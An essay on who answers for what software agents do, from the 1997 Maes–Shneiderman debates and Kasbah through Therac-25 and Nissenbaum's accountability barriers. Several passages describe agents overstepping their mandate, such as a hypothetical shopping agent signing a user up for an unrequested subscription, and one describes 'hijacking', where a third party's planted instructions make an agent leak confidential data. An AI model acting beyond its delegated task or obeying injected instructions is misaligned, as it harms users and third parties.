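# Responsibility and User Autonomy When Software Agents Act for People

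## What it means for software to act on a person's behalf

A software agent is a program that takes steps on its own to carry out a task a person has delegated to it. The task may be selling a second-hand record, moving a meeting, ordering groceries or fixing a bug in code. The person also gives the program some power to spend money, send messages or delete files in their name, and the program often uses it while they are busy elsewhere. Since the 1980s, researchers have debated who is responsible for what such programs do and whether the people who rely on them stay in charge of their own affairs.

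Lawyers used the word "agent" long before programmers did. In law it means a person who acts for another, such as a broker who signs a contract for a client. The client can dismiss the broker, demand an explanation or sue. None of this works on a program, so it helps to call the person a "legal agent" and keep "agent" for software.

### A definition from 1997

In two public debates in 1997, Pattie Maes, founder of the Software Agents Group at the MIT Media Laboratory, gave a compact account of what makes a program an agent. Her opponent was Ben Shneiderman, head of the Human-Computer Interaction Laboratory at the University of Maryland. They first debated in January at IUI 97, a conference on intelligent user interfaces, with Jim Alty as moderator. They debated again in March at CHI 97, a conference on human-computer interaction in Atlanta, and the conference's press release lists Jim Miller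 of Apple as referee (CHI 97, 1997). *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), published at the end of the year, contains excerpts from the debates.

Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, a term he coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user points at things on a screen and sees the effect at once. One of his examples, FilmFinder, shows 1,500 films as dots. The display changes only when the user acts, such as by dragging a slider to remove long or old films, and it updates within a tenth of a second.

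According to Maes, an agent differs from that kind of program in four ways. It is personalised, working from the user's habits, preferences and interests. It is proactive, so it can start something without a command, such as recommending a film the user never searched for. It is long-running and carries on while the user does other things. It is also adaptive, tracking the user's interests as they change. Maes compared the agent to a travel agent, who buys a ticket based on what he or she knows about the client. She did not expect agents to replace Shneiderman's kind of interface, and thought users should always be able to bypass the agent and do the job by hand.

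Older definitions were broader. Crowston and Malone (1988), in *Computational Agents to Support Cooperative Work*, required only goals that come from a person, a set of actions, and triggers that start the actions. They pointed out that a telephone answering machine meets this definition. It would not meet Maes's, because it learns nothing about its owner. In practice, Maes's four features come in degrees, and a program can act for a person without having all of them, as her own best-known example did without the fourth.

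### Selling a CD through Kasbah

Kasbah was a Web marketplace where people's agents bought and sold goods among themselves. Chavez and Maes described the prototype in *Kasbah* in 1996. In the debate with Shneiderman, Maes gave the example of an owner telling an agent to sell a CD, U2's *The Joshua Tree*. The agent has two months to sell it, and should start at $12, go no lower than $9, and keep the price high until near the end.

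In Kasbah, the owner decided what to sell, the opening price, the lowest acceptable price, the deadline and how stubbornly the agent should bargain. Two other options on the form let the owner require approval before the agent closed a deal and request an email when it reached an agreement. The owner could also change the prices and the deadline at any time, and read a log of every offer the agent had made or received.

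Within those limits the program worked out the rest. Its asking price fell from $12 to $9 along a curve that was straight, quadratic or cubic, as the owner chose. Chavez and Maes drew the curves without printing a formula, but one that fits is

p(t) = 12 − 3 × (t/T)ⁿ

where t is the time gone by, T is the two months, and n is 1, 2 or 3. A stubborn seller picks n = 3. Halfway through, the agent then asks about $11.63, against $10.50 on the straight line, and on day 54 of 60 it has come down to $9.81. A sale in the prototype's log bears the straight-line version out: an agent with an opening price of 100, a floor of 50 and 226 seconds to sell closed at 79 after 96 seconds, where the formula gives 78.8.

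The agent approached interested buyers' agents one at a time, starting with those it had not yet contacted, and accepted the first offer that met its current price. In a test with playing cards and play money, owners were disappointed when their agents accepted an offer while a better one was available, even though most of them knew how the agents worked. Chavez and Maes had written this rule into the program, and the form had no setting for it. They had therefore made much of what one might loosely call the agent's decision before anyone used it to sell anything.

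In *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace*, Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues tested a simplified version of Kasbah on October 30, 1996, with 171 guests at an industry symposium, each of whom had three objects and 50 units of play money. In six hours the guests created 625 agents, of which 510 made deals. These deals bound the agents' owners, and some owners ended up with more purchases than they could pay for, partly because the system did not limit agents' offers to what their owners had. The organisers kept spare goods and money at a counter to complete a sale when one side failed to appear. For the next trial, which would have no such counter, they planned a way for people to report anyone who went back on an agent's deal. One day of trading with play money is not enough to estimate how often real buyers would default. But without the counter, a buyer's careless instructions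 would have harmed sellers who had no part in giving them, as the organisers evidently expected.

### What agents do for people in late 2026

The range of errands has widened a good deal since then. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI released on July 17, 2025 (AI Agent Index, *ChatGPT Agent*), works on its own virtual computer with two browsers and a terminal (a window for typed commands), and it can look up the user's calendar (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT agent*). Users who sign it in to websites or connect their apps give it access to their email, files and account settings, and it can then share a file or change a setting for them. They can also schedule recurring tasks. OpenAI describes these features in the September 2026 version of its help page, *ChatGPT agent*, and promises there that the product will ask for confirmation before high-impact actions. The launch examples in ITPro's *Everything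 you need to know about OpenAI's new agent for ChatGPT* included rearranging meetings, updating spreadsheets, and planning and buying the ingredients for a "Japanese breakfast for four". OpenAI's *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a service in which undecided shoppers describe what they want, refine it in conversation and compare the options. Agents also handle reports of faults in shared code for programmers, a use mentioned in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025).

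Kasbah's form required the owner to set a lowest price. An order for a Japanese breakfast, by itself, includes no price, shop or brand, so the agent has far more to decide and the user knows less in advance about what it will choose.

These cases all involve the same few parties. The user is the person the agent acts for. The developer builds the agent, and is also its provider if it runs the agent as a service. A third party is anyone affected by the agent's actions who did not deploy it, such as a shop, a website owner or a stranger who receives an email. The MIT group both developed and provided Kasbah's agents, though Chavez and Maes meant to let outsiders plug in their own, which would have had a developer other than the provider. OpenAI is both the developer and the provider of ChatGPT agent.

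Feng and colleagues extend the word "user" to any entity that makes the initial request, so a chatbot that consults a specialised medical agent counts as that agent's user. This definition is useful for describing systems in which agents call on other agents, but less useful for deciding who should be held responsible for a mistake, where the person at the start of the chain matters more.

### Four senses of responsibility

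Maes agreed in 1997 that people should take responsibility for their agents, but she did not spell out what this would involve, and the word covers several things. Suppose that the owner of the CD sells it to a friend over lunch and forgets to withdraw the agent, which sells the same disc to a stranger the next morning. (The case is not far-fetched. At the 1996 symposium Chavez and colleagues saw plenty of trading behind the agents' backs.)

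In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues build on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart and count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test the double sale had many causes, including the owner's lapse of memory, the agent's offer, the stranger's bid, and the program's lack of any check that the disc was still for sale.

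Blame is narrower than causation because it normally requires control and knowledge. The owner knew that the disc was gone and could have withdrawn the agent, so the owner is to blame. Had the owner withdrawn it and a bug kept it running, the owner would still be one of the causes but hardly at fault, and attention would shift to the developer. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can cause things and have tasks, but deny that it can bear moral or legal responsibility. No legal system treats it as a legal person, and on their view it is not a moral agent because it cannot choose to act differently. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion because it lacks consciousness or understanding. A company can bear both kinds of responsibility.

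Accountability means having to explain an outcome and take the blame or the consequences for it. A stranger affected by a software agent will turn to its owner for an explanation, whether or not a bug caused the outcome. Crowston and Malone raised this concern about billing software that keeps sending reminders and ignores the customer's replies. They wanted third parties to be able to appeal directly to the person behind the agent. Porter and colleagues treat accountability as part of moral responsibility but distinguish it from authorship, since one person may be the author of an outcome while another is open to sanction for it.

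Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm, and someone who did nothing wrong can be liable, as when an employer pays for an employee's negligence. Sources differ on how closely liability depends on causation. Porter and colleagues make causation a necessary condition of legal liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), which deals with AI in safety-critical systems, holds that a person can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. The two positions are compatible if the law requires only that somebody caused the harm and decides separately who pays.

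Hart's list also includes role-responsibility, the duties that come with a position, such as an engineer's duty to make a product acceptably safe. These duties apply before anything goes wrong, and people later assign blame largely by whether someone met them.

### Two senses of autonomy

User autonomy is a person's ability to act on their own decisions, guided by their own reasons and goals. Agent autonomy is how far an agent acts without step-by-step human direction. An increase in one does not necessarily reduce the other, although the shared word may suggest that it does.

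Feng and colleagues treat an agent's autonomy as a choice developers make separately from how capable the agent is. They sort agents into five levels by the role that remains for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. On this scale, a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while one that can only do arithmetic has a lot if it runs all day in the background unwatched. In Kasbah, turning off the approval switch changed the owner from an approver to something close to an observer with a log to read.

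*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium, describes three kinds of scale, based on the agent's performance on tasks, its role toward the user, or the user's role toward it. "Consultant" is a role for the AI on one of these scales and for the user on another, so a claim that a product has reached "level 3 autonomy" means little unless the reader knows whose role the number describes.

None of these numbers measures the user's autonomy. An owner who dislikes haggling, sets a floor of $9 and leaves the bargaining to the agent is still acting on their own reasons. People also do not necessarily leave a highly autonomous agent alone. At the 1996 symposium, users changed or deleted their agents 6.5 times on average, and some skipped sessions to stand at the kiosks and follow every move.

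A person can also lose autonomy to an agent that asks about everything, if it offers only choices that suit somebody else. Crowston and Malone warned that an agent may impose its values on the user, either because it is badly designed and inflexible or because its designers built in a theory of how the work should be done. Sometimes this is intentional, and the software serves a manager by controlling the user. Information Lens, a mail-sorting program from Malone's group, let each user set the rules. An employee could automatically delete every message from the boss, and Crowston and Malone were content to rely on the likely damage to the employee's career to discourage this.

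## The demand that users answer for their agents

An employee who wrote an Information Lens rule to delete the boss's messages knew what the rule would do, so the employee was clearly at fault. In 1997, Ben Shneiderman worried about programs whose users did not know what the programs would do, and he opened the January debate by calling responsibility its central issue. He and Pattie Maes both thought that people should answer for the software they use, Shneiderman because users control the program and Maes because they delegate the task to it. These reasons lead to different conclusions when an agent does something its user could not have foreseen.

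### Shneiderman's argument from control

Shneiderman started from direct manipulation, in which users see the effect of each action at once and can reverse it if it did not help. With practice they can predict what the program will do and feel in control of it. People who feel in control, he argued, will accept responsibility for the result. One of his examples in Shneiderman and Maes is LifeLines, a prototype for Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice that shows a young offender's case history on one screen. It draws each placement as a line and keeps any mention of suicide risk in plain view, so an official with the screen open has little excuse for overlooking the warning.

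In his paper for the January conference, *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces*, Shneiderman described what happens when a program adapts itself unexpectedly. Users stop to see what has changed, and may become anxious because they cannot predict the next change or restore the earlier state. Asking them before each change helps, but it interrupts their work. He cited pilots who switch off autopilots and owners of video recorders who do not trust themselves to program a recording. These cases suggest that people avoid machines they cannot predict. His further claim, that predictability makes users readier to accept blame, is plausible, but these cases do not show it, and the results he reported for his own group's film and house finders concerned speed, comprehension and satisfaction.

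Shneiderman did not object to complicated machinery that users don't see. Turning a car's ignition key sets off algorithms that adjust to temperature and air pressure, but for the driver the key always does the same thing. In the debate he conceded "half a point" to Maes, accepting that software could adapt out of sight as long as the user could still predict its behaviour.

He also told the audience that talk of "intelligent, autonomous agents" undermines human responsibility, and he offered to produce numerous articles from the popular press that made the computer seem the responsible party. He held that a programmer or an operator is always the cause of a computer failure. He thought human-like characters on the screen make the confusion worse because they mislead users and deprive them of the feeling that they did the job themselves. He added in his paper that advocates of agents usually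 avoid discussing responsibility and rarely let users monitor an agent's performance. He complained that the organisers of a conference on autonomous agents had refused to include supervision among its topics.

### Maes's argument from delegation

Maes had earlier listed whether users should be responsible for their agents' actions among the unanswered questions in *Intelligent Software* (1995). The same year, she told *Wired* that people would question who was responsible when an agent took up too much time on a machine or bought something its user did not want. Elon University keeps the interview in its archive of predictions.

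Maes said in the debate that people "indeed should" take responsibility for their agents, because the software runs on their behalf and they have delegated certain tasks to it. She saw no reason to treat the problem as specific to agents rather than common to all software. Her written statement for the March debate, in *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997), looked forward to people no longer "taking responsibility for every move the computer makes". This is compatible with her answer in the debate if users are responsible for handing over the task and for how it turns out, but not for each step. Maes compared the arrangement to taking a car to a mechanic. She does not know exactly how the mechanic will fix it, and does not mind as long as the result is more or less satisfactory and saves her time.

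Maes attached conditions to this. Users must be able to understand what an agent does and where its limits lie, and to take back control when they want it. She also chose tasks in which mistakes do little harm. When an audience member asked about medical systems and cockpits, she replied that she had been working on a completely different kind of application, where an agent might pick the wrong Web page. She thought it would be very hard to make agents that always do the right thing. In the *Wired* interview, also in Elon University's archive, she advised adjusting an agent's autonomy to how serious a mistake would be. Kasbah's lowest price similarly limited how much money an owner could lose to bad bargaining.

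### When the agent surprises its user

Suppose someone asks an agent to buy the ingredients for breakfast for four, and the agent signs them up for a weekly delivery because the first box is free. Nothing on the screen suggested that it might do this. By Shneiderman's reasoning, the programmer is responsible because the user had no control over this step, and should redesign the agent so that users can anticipate such steps. Maes's reasoning is that the user delegated the shopping and the agent acted on their behalf, so the shop can reasonably ask the user to answer for the order, or at least to explain it.

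Both arguments have weak points. A user who never checks what an agent is doing has little control over it, but it would be odd to excuse them for that. Shneiderman's argument therefore has to count the control a user could have exercised as well as the control they did exercise. Under the delegation argument, somebody has to decide what a task covers, such as whether "buy the ingredients" includes a subscription. Without a further condition, a developer could also release an erratic agent and leave its customers to answer for it. Maes's requirement that users understand their agents guards against this, but she presented it as a principle of good design and did not say whether users must still answer when a developer ignores it. If they need not, her position comes close to Shneiderman's.

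Her comparison with software in general is also open to doubt. *Product liability*, a student project page from Swarthmore College, takes up Carey Heckman and Jacob Wobbrock's point that damage from most software can be traced to the user's input or the system's programming, whereas an autonomous agent may behave in a way its user did not expect. The students concluded that the designers of such agents would bear much more of the blame than the users. Ordinary programs also have bugs that surprise people, so the difference is one of degree, but it grows as an agent makes more decisions for itself.

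An incident at the March debate does not fit Shneiderman's argument neatly. Maes suggested that the autofocus cameras Shneiderman used were a sort of agent. While they were speaking, Alan Wexelblat was photographing the event with Shneiderman's camera, and almost all of the pictures came out too blurred to use. The camera focused on whatever was in a narrow area at the centre of the frame. Wexelblat did not know this and pointed it at the stage, so it focused on a poster in the background.

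In a note printed beside the debate, Shneiderman divided responsibility for the mistake three ways. He accepted a share for failing to instruct Wexelblat, suggested that Wexelblat might take a share as the direct user, and assigned the rest to the manufacturer for a design without appropriate feedback. His own share and the manufacturer's are based on control, because either could have prevented the mistake, Shneiderman with a sentence of advice. But Wexelblat had no way to predict the result and got a share merely for using the camera, which is closer to Maes's reasoning. The camera also followed a fixed rule that anyone could learn. If it had focused in ways that no instruction could explain, Shneiderman's advice would have been useless, and the manufacturer would have borne more of the blame.

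### Norman's safeguards

A user who cannot predict an agent may still have some control over it. In *How Might People Interact with Agents* (1997), the cognitive scientist Donald Norman proposed safeguards that do not depend on prediction. He wanted users always to be able to trace the sequence of an agent's actions and undo any that seemed unwarranted. They should also feel sure that private matters would stay private, and the agent should take no expensive or unwanted action without explicit permission. Norman expected people to want a report of everything at first but to find this annoying once they trusted the agent. They should then be able to reduce the reports but still call up a full one, much as people like to review their bank records although they seldom find an error.

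With these safeguards, the user in the breakfast example could refuse the subscription beforehand or cancel it afterwards, and could see how the agent chose it. Norman admitted that nobody yet knew how to provide all this. Some acts also cannot be undone, such as sending an email that a stranger has already read. Norman distinguished the social task of reassuring users that all is going to plan from the technical task of building a system that really is under control. Shneiderman's argument tends to blur this distinction. Users may wrongly believe they control an agent, in which case their willingness to take responsibility does not show that they should.

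### Bainbridge's objection

Permission, reports and the power to step in all depend on people supervising machines well. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to doubt that they do. She was writing mainly about process plants, with some examples from flight decks. She observed that designers who consider the human operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest, usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

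People are bad at both monitoring an automated process and taking over from it. Studies of vigilance found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source of information where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Taking over requires skills that deteriorate without use and a sense of what the process has been doing. Operators of manual plants might arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get this sense, but someone who must step in suddenly has no time for it.

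Bainbridge's other objection applies even to a perfectly attentive supervisor. If a computer decides faster than a person can and takes more factors into account, nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, and may have no good basis for that if the company brought in the computer because human judgement was inadequate. She called this "an impossible task". She wrote that the remaining job is very boring but very responsible, and that it gives people no opportunity to acquire or maintain the qualities the responsibility requires.

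Her objection weakens Shneiderman's argument, because a clear display gives control only to someone who is paying attention to it. It also weakens Maes's, because a user who takes a task back must still know how to do it. Maes accepted in the debate that people who never fix their cars will not learn about cars, and saw no problem as long as a mechanic was always available. That reply does not cover cases where the user has to step in because the agent has failed.

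Only part of the objection to relying on human monitors in a chemical plant applies to a shopping agent. Nobody has to watch a shopping agent through the night, and the half-hour limit has little bearing on someone reading a log the next morning. The problem of checking decisions does carry over, since a user who asks an agent to compare hundreds of products cannot easily tell whether it compared them well. Bainbridge proposed making the computer decide by methods and at a speed that the operator can follow, even where this is less efficient. She also wanted failures in automatic systems to be obvious.

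*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge and treats people's variability as an indispensable asset, whereas the field of human factors has tended to see it as a liability to eliminate or control. If the paper is right, people's ability to adapt is a good reason to keep them involved, but it does not by itself make it fair to blame them when they miss something.

### From users to everyone else

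By 2007 Shneiderman was directing his warnings at the people who build and run automated systems. He wrote that designers who call a system autonomous may assume it is highly reliable, and so give operators less feedback and control and keep no record of its performance. He reminded designers, programmers and operators that they are legally liable and financially accountable. One of his examples was the car airbag, which by early estimates saved 1,500 to 2,500 lives a year in the United States but may also have killed 25 to 50 children a year in low-speed crashes. Drivers cannot control an airbag as it inflates, but developers later added a control that lets them change the settings in advance if a child is in the passenger seat.

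In his 2021 essay *Human-Centered AI*, Shneiderman looked back on the debates with Maes and reversed his argument. In 1997 he had said that users would accept responsibility because they could predict the program. He now wrote that people who depend on automation must be able to anticipate what happens "because they, not the machines, are responsible". Users are responsible from the start, so designers must give them a program they can predict. This brings his starting point close to Maes's, although he asks more of designers than she did. He also spread the work of accountability well beyond the user, calling for the equivalent of a flight data recorder in every robot, companies that report all failures and near misses, and independent oversight modeled on the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents. A year later, in *Ensuring Human Control over AI-Infused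 Systems* (2022), he still treated control as the central question and traced it back to the first human uses of fire.

Maes has become critical of how developers build agents. In *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, an article by Reece Rogers for *Wired*, she was as optimistic as ever about personal automation but described engineers as "extremely naive" about human-computer interaction. She thinks agents are still easily tricked and people trust AI tools when they should not. Users who misplace their trust do not understand their agents in the sense she required in 1997, which weakens the case for making them answer for everything the agents do.

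*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) gives an example that neither argument handles well. In "hijacking", a malicious third party instructs someone's agent to pass on confidential information, which can then be used to ruin the user's reputation or finances or to find more targets. The user neither foresaw the theft nor delegated it, and at most answers for having given the agent access to the information. The paper concludes that developers should not build fully autonomous agents, particularly ones that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints, because these could override human control. This goes further than Shneiderman, who in 1997 asked for better interfaces to keep users in control.

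The 2014 article *Recommendations for Future Development of Artificial Agents* offers a milder alternative. It rejects the fear that agents may develop until no human can be responsible for them. It argues that developers should divide tasks between people and machines, and assign duties to the human operators, so that humans can be responsible. Bainbridge's objection still applies to those operators, because giving someone the duty to watch a machine does not make them able to do it.

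Answering for agents is harder when one person directs several at once. *The Control Room for Agentic AI*, from the Swedish research institute RISE, argues that the scarce resource is then the person's capacity to understand enough of what is happening to steer and judge it. RISE also describes an experiment in which a group of agents worked for two weeks on a larger software product with minimal human involvement. The agents fell into loops while every intermediate result had to be perfectly validated before the next step. They made progress only once they could continue with code that was good enough and fix its shortcomings later. RISE concludes that control cannot consist of checking every small step by hand, and that designers have to build in feedback, stopping points and suitable forms of responsibility.

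This supports Maes's idea that a person can answer for a task without answering for every step, at least in programming, where a later step can correct an earlier one. An agent that has paid a shop or sent an email may not be able to undo it.

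## How blame gets lost between user, developer and machine

When an agent pays the wrong shop, several people can usually explain why someone else is to blame. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how this happens in two essays, published in 1994 and 1996, when few people had ever used an agent. She adopted the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. With software, different people often meet these two conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary of her argument in *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, the programmer or designer is typically at fault, while the user caused the harm.

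Nissenbaum called people accountable when they step forward to answer for harm they are to blame for, and she worried that nobody would do so in a computerised society. She described four barriers to accountability. The first, which she called the problem of many hands, is that so many people contribute to a system that it is hard to tell who is to blame. Second, developers present errors as "bugs", a natural hazard of programming that is nobody's fault. Third, people make the computer a scapegoat and stop looking for the person responsible. Fourth, software companies claim ownership of their products but deny liability for the harm those products cause.

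### The Therac-25

Nissenbaum drew on the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machine gave six patients massive overdoses, which contributed to three deaths. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and regulators' files.

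In March 1986 an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron beam. She corrected the letter, pressed the return key several times to accept the other settings and started the treatment. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". It also showed that it had delivered only 6 of the 202 units she had asked for, so she pressed a key to proceed, as she always did when the machine paused. The patient, alone in a shielded room, had felt something like hot coffee on his back and was getting up to find help when the beam came on again. The video link to the room was off that day and the audio was out of order. He died of complications five months later. Three weeks after his accident, the same operator made and corrected the same mistake with another patient, who died within a month.

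The operator triggered the harm, but it is hard to fault her. The manual did not explain the malfunction codes, and she testified that her instructors had spoken of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose virtually impossible. One programmer had written the software over several years, starting from routines made for an earlier machine, the Therac-6. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that it also contained routines from another machine, the Therac-20. American rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report injuries, so clinics heard of each other's accidents late and mostly by word of mouth. Leveson and Turner warn that attributing an accident to a single cause is usually a serious mistake. Contributors can still be at fault when an accident has several causes, but each can easily point to another cause.

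Once the operator had entered the type of beam, the program took about eight seconds to set the magnets that steer it. It was supposed to check for corrections throughout that time, but the flag that enabled the check was cleared after the first magnet. If the operator made a correction quickly enough, one part of the program missed it while another part read it and moved the equipment into position for electrons. The machine then fired a beam of X-ray strength, with a current around a hundred times higher than electron treatment needs, without the filter that normally weakens it. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked this out with the operator by practising her corrections until he could make them fast enough to trigger the fault.

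The Therac-20 contained the same error. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on one, it blew fuses whenever a new class arrived and edited the settings in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because separate electrical circuits prevented the beam from turning on. AECL left these circuits out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Blaming the deaths on the bug alone leaves out this decision, which made the bug dangerous. AECL's 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, yet it put the chance that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹ without justifying the number.

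Too much faith in a machine can end the search for a responsible person as early as blaming the machine does. After the second accident, in Hamilton, Ontario, AECL's staff could not reproduce the fault, but they suspected a switch, replaced its design and claimed to have made the machine safer by at least five orders of magnitude. When a clinic in Yakima, Washington, reported a patient with strange striped burns, AECL replied that neither a malfunction nor an operator's error could have caused them. The clinic's staff believed this, partly because of the claimed improvement, and even X-rayed the patient's heating pad.

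AECL claimed proprietary rights in the software's design, and in one lawsuit its employees could tell the lawyers nothing about the programmer's education or experience. The parties settled before the lawyers could question him. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a teaching case that applies Nissenbaum's barriers to the accidents, treats this sort of secrecy towards investigators as part of the ownership barrier. It also gives the number of deaths as six, apparently confusing deaths with accidents. A settlement may compensate a patient without anyone having to explain in public what went wrong. For this kind of reason, Nissenbaum recommended keeping accountability separate from the duty to compensate.

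### An agent built from other people's parts

Several companies may have built an agent that orders breakfast. Suppose one company trained the language model, another wrote the tool that lets it use a web browser, and a small provider combined the two and decided that purchases under $100 need no approval. The user typed a one-sentence request, and the agent signed them up for a weekly delivery because the subscription box on the shop's page was already ticked. The model's developer can say that it never designed the model for shopping, the toolmaker that its tool displayed the page correctly, the provider that it did not write the model, and the user that they never mentioned a subscription.

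In *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, Nissenbaum and three colleagues apply her barriers to machine learning (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). They argue that learned models make the problem of many hands recursive, because a system may include a model that is itself the work of many hands. If the makers of a general-purpose model were vague about what it was for, they may share the blame when somebody else puts it to a specific use that does harm. But Cooper and colleagues regard tracing the harm as a solvable technical problem. They recommend setting standards for model reuse and auditing every stage of development, not only the end. In the breakfast case, a record of the page the tool returned and the step the model took next would show where the subscription came in, but not whether the provider should have required approval.

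The excuse of "bugs" has also changed. In 1996 calling an error inevitable may have been just an excuse, but nobody can remove all the errors from a statistical model. Cooper and colleagues imagine a system that detects skin cancer with 94 percent accuracy. If it misses a patient's tumour, its developers can say that they always expected some mistakes, and if its accuracy falls well below 94 percent, they can call that a bug. They can also switch between the two excuses. When someone refuses to accept the overall error rate as a reason for one patient's harm, the developers call that case a bug, and when someone objects to that, they reply that the system is performing as specified. A provider whose agent gets 98 orders in 100 right could do the same with the breakfast subscription. Yet people chose the error rate at which to release the agent and decided whether it should check with the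 user before paying.

People are more tempted to blame a computer when its developers describe it as intelligent. Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet in a shooting, since a bullet plays a causal role but has no intentions. People can also blame randomness. For example, the order of training examples can change how well a model detects tumours. Cooper and colleagues object to treating the missed tumours as bad luck when somebody chose to depend on the randomness. The same objection applies when an agent handles a purchase correctly one day and wrongly the next.

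Cooper and colleagues also found companies using the ownership barrier against their own customers. Some manufacturers of robots and self-driving systems blame accidents on the user, even if the interface was unclear or the company misled people about what the product could do. They call this "the human user as scapegoat" and cite accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot. An agent's provider could do much the same by requiring users in its terms to check every order, while advertising that the agent saves them the trouble.

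In 1996, Nissenbaum argued that accountability depends on blameworthy people stepping forward. The 2022 paper adds an idea from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relationship in which one party must explain itself to a forum that can question, judge and perhaps penalise it. This requires deciding in advance who must answer, for what, to whom and under which circumstances. The shop that packed the unwanted boxes might then be entitled to an explanation even if it could not prove that anyone was at fault.

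Cooper and colleagues see one reason for hope in research on unfair algorithms. Many computer scientists traced discrimination to biased data and tried to build training methods that correct for it, when they could have dismissed it as a bug or an inherent feature of statistics. This shows that a profession can stop accepting an excuse, although better training methods do not help an injured person find out whom to ask for an explanation.

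### Whether people blame the machine

Friedman and Millett (1995), in *It's the Computer's Fault*, studied whether people really blame computers, as the scapegoat barrier implies, or only talk as if they do. They interviewed 29 male computer science students at a research university in California for an hour and a half each. (They tried to include as many women, but too few had enrolled in the subject.) They asked whether computers can make decisions and have intentions, then described two errors, one in which a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation and one in which a computer rejected a qualified job applicant. They varied the human involvement from none, to a low-ranking operator such as a hospital orderly, to an expert with authority such as the attending physician.

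Seventy-nine percent of the students said that computers make decisions, and 45 percent said that computers have intentions. Eighty-three percent attributed at least one of these to computers, and 41 percent attributed both. Far fewer, an average of 21 percent, blamed the computer for the error, and this share did not differ significantly between the scenarios or with the amount of human involvement.

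The students' reasons matter more than the percentage, which amounts to about six people. When they blamed the computer, 96 percent of their justifications referred to its part in causing the harm. When they blamed people, 80 percent referred to a failure to meet a reasonable standard, such as negligence. These students seem to have used "blame" in both a causal and a moral sense, so that a computer can "deserve" blame causally while the hospital deserves it morally. That is less worrying than a belief that computers are guilty, but it could still lead people to stop at the first explanation they find.

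Friedman and Millett took the result as a warning against designing software to behave like a social partner, and wanted systems to make clear that a human is responsible. In work with Peter Kahn, Friedman favoured direct manipulation for the same purpose, as Shneiderman did, because it makes the computer less noticeable as a separate actor. Friedman and Millett's evidence is old and comes from a narrow group of students, nearly all of whom also explained computer decisions by saying that computers follow fixed rules or lack free will. People may find that explanation less natural when an agent answers them in fluent sentences, so a similar study today could well produce a higher figure.

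### The responsibility gap

Nissenbaum's barriers hide people who are responsible, but in 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that no one may be responsible for some of the things a learning machine does. Although a manufacturer normally answers for defects in its products, a machine that learns can act in ways its manufacturer could not foresee or control. Matthias concluded that society must either ban such machines or accept this "responsibility gap".

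Matthias's argument relies on the control and knowledge that blame normally requires. A later version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry adds the freedom to act otherwise. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to agents. The law cannot hold the agent responsible, and neither the developer nor the user can predict what it will do, even though the user wrote the instructions. The agent may depart from them because its goals are misaligned, it makes something up, an error occurs or a third party slips it other instructions. It could thus commit a crime for which no one is responsible.

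But this list counts against the conclusion. A developer who knows four ways in which agents go wrong can foresee that some orders will go wrong, and prepare for it, without knowing which ones. People commonly answer for risks they knew about, even if they did not predict the particular accident. A brewery that sends out a lorry with worn brakes is still to blame for a crash, though it could not have said where the lorry would crash.

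What counts as foreseeable also changes. The encyclopedia includes Batya Friedman's example of a programmer who released an experimental computer worm on the internet and lost control when it copied itself much faster than he had expected. Worms were new then, so it was fair to wonder whether he had been negligent, but nobody would accept that excuse now. If Matthias's gap comes from inexperience, it should narrow as developers and users learn how agents fail, though each new kind of agent could widen it again for a while.

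John Ladd, in a 1989 essay on computers and responsibility, and Arthur Kuflik, a decade later, held that whoever oversees a computer is responsible for the decision to use it at all and can reverse that decision. On this view, a user who gives an agent a payment card is responsible for doing so, even if they could not foresee what it would buy. Ladd added that one person's responsibility does not cancel another's, so finding that the user was careless does not excuse the provider. Ladd and Nissenbaum both recommended presuming that someone is responsible, however hard it is to find out who. Nissenbaum allowed an exception if careful consideration shows that the malfunction was no one's fault.

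Her exception leaves a small gap, where everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway. Ordinary accidents are like this too, and the law can still make somebody pay. The disagreement is therefore about whether releasing an agent with a known rate of serious errors can count as careful. Matthias's argument is strongest where the benefits justify the release and no affordable safeguard would have helped. It is weak in the breakfast case, because a single question before payment would have prevented the subscription.

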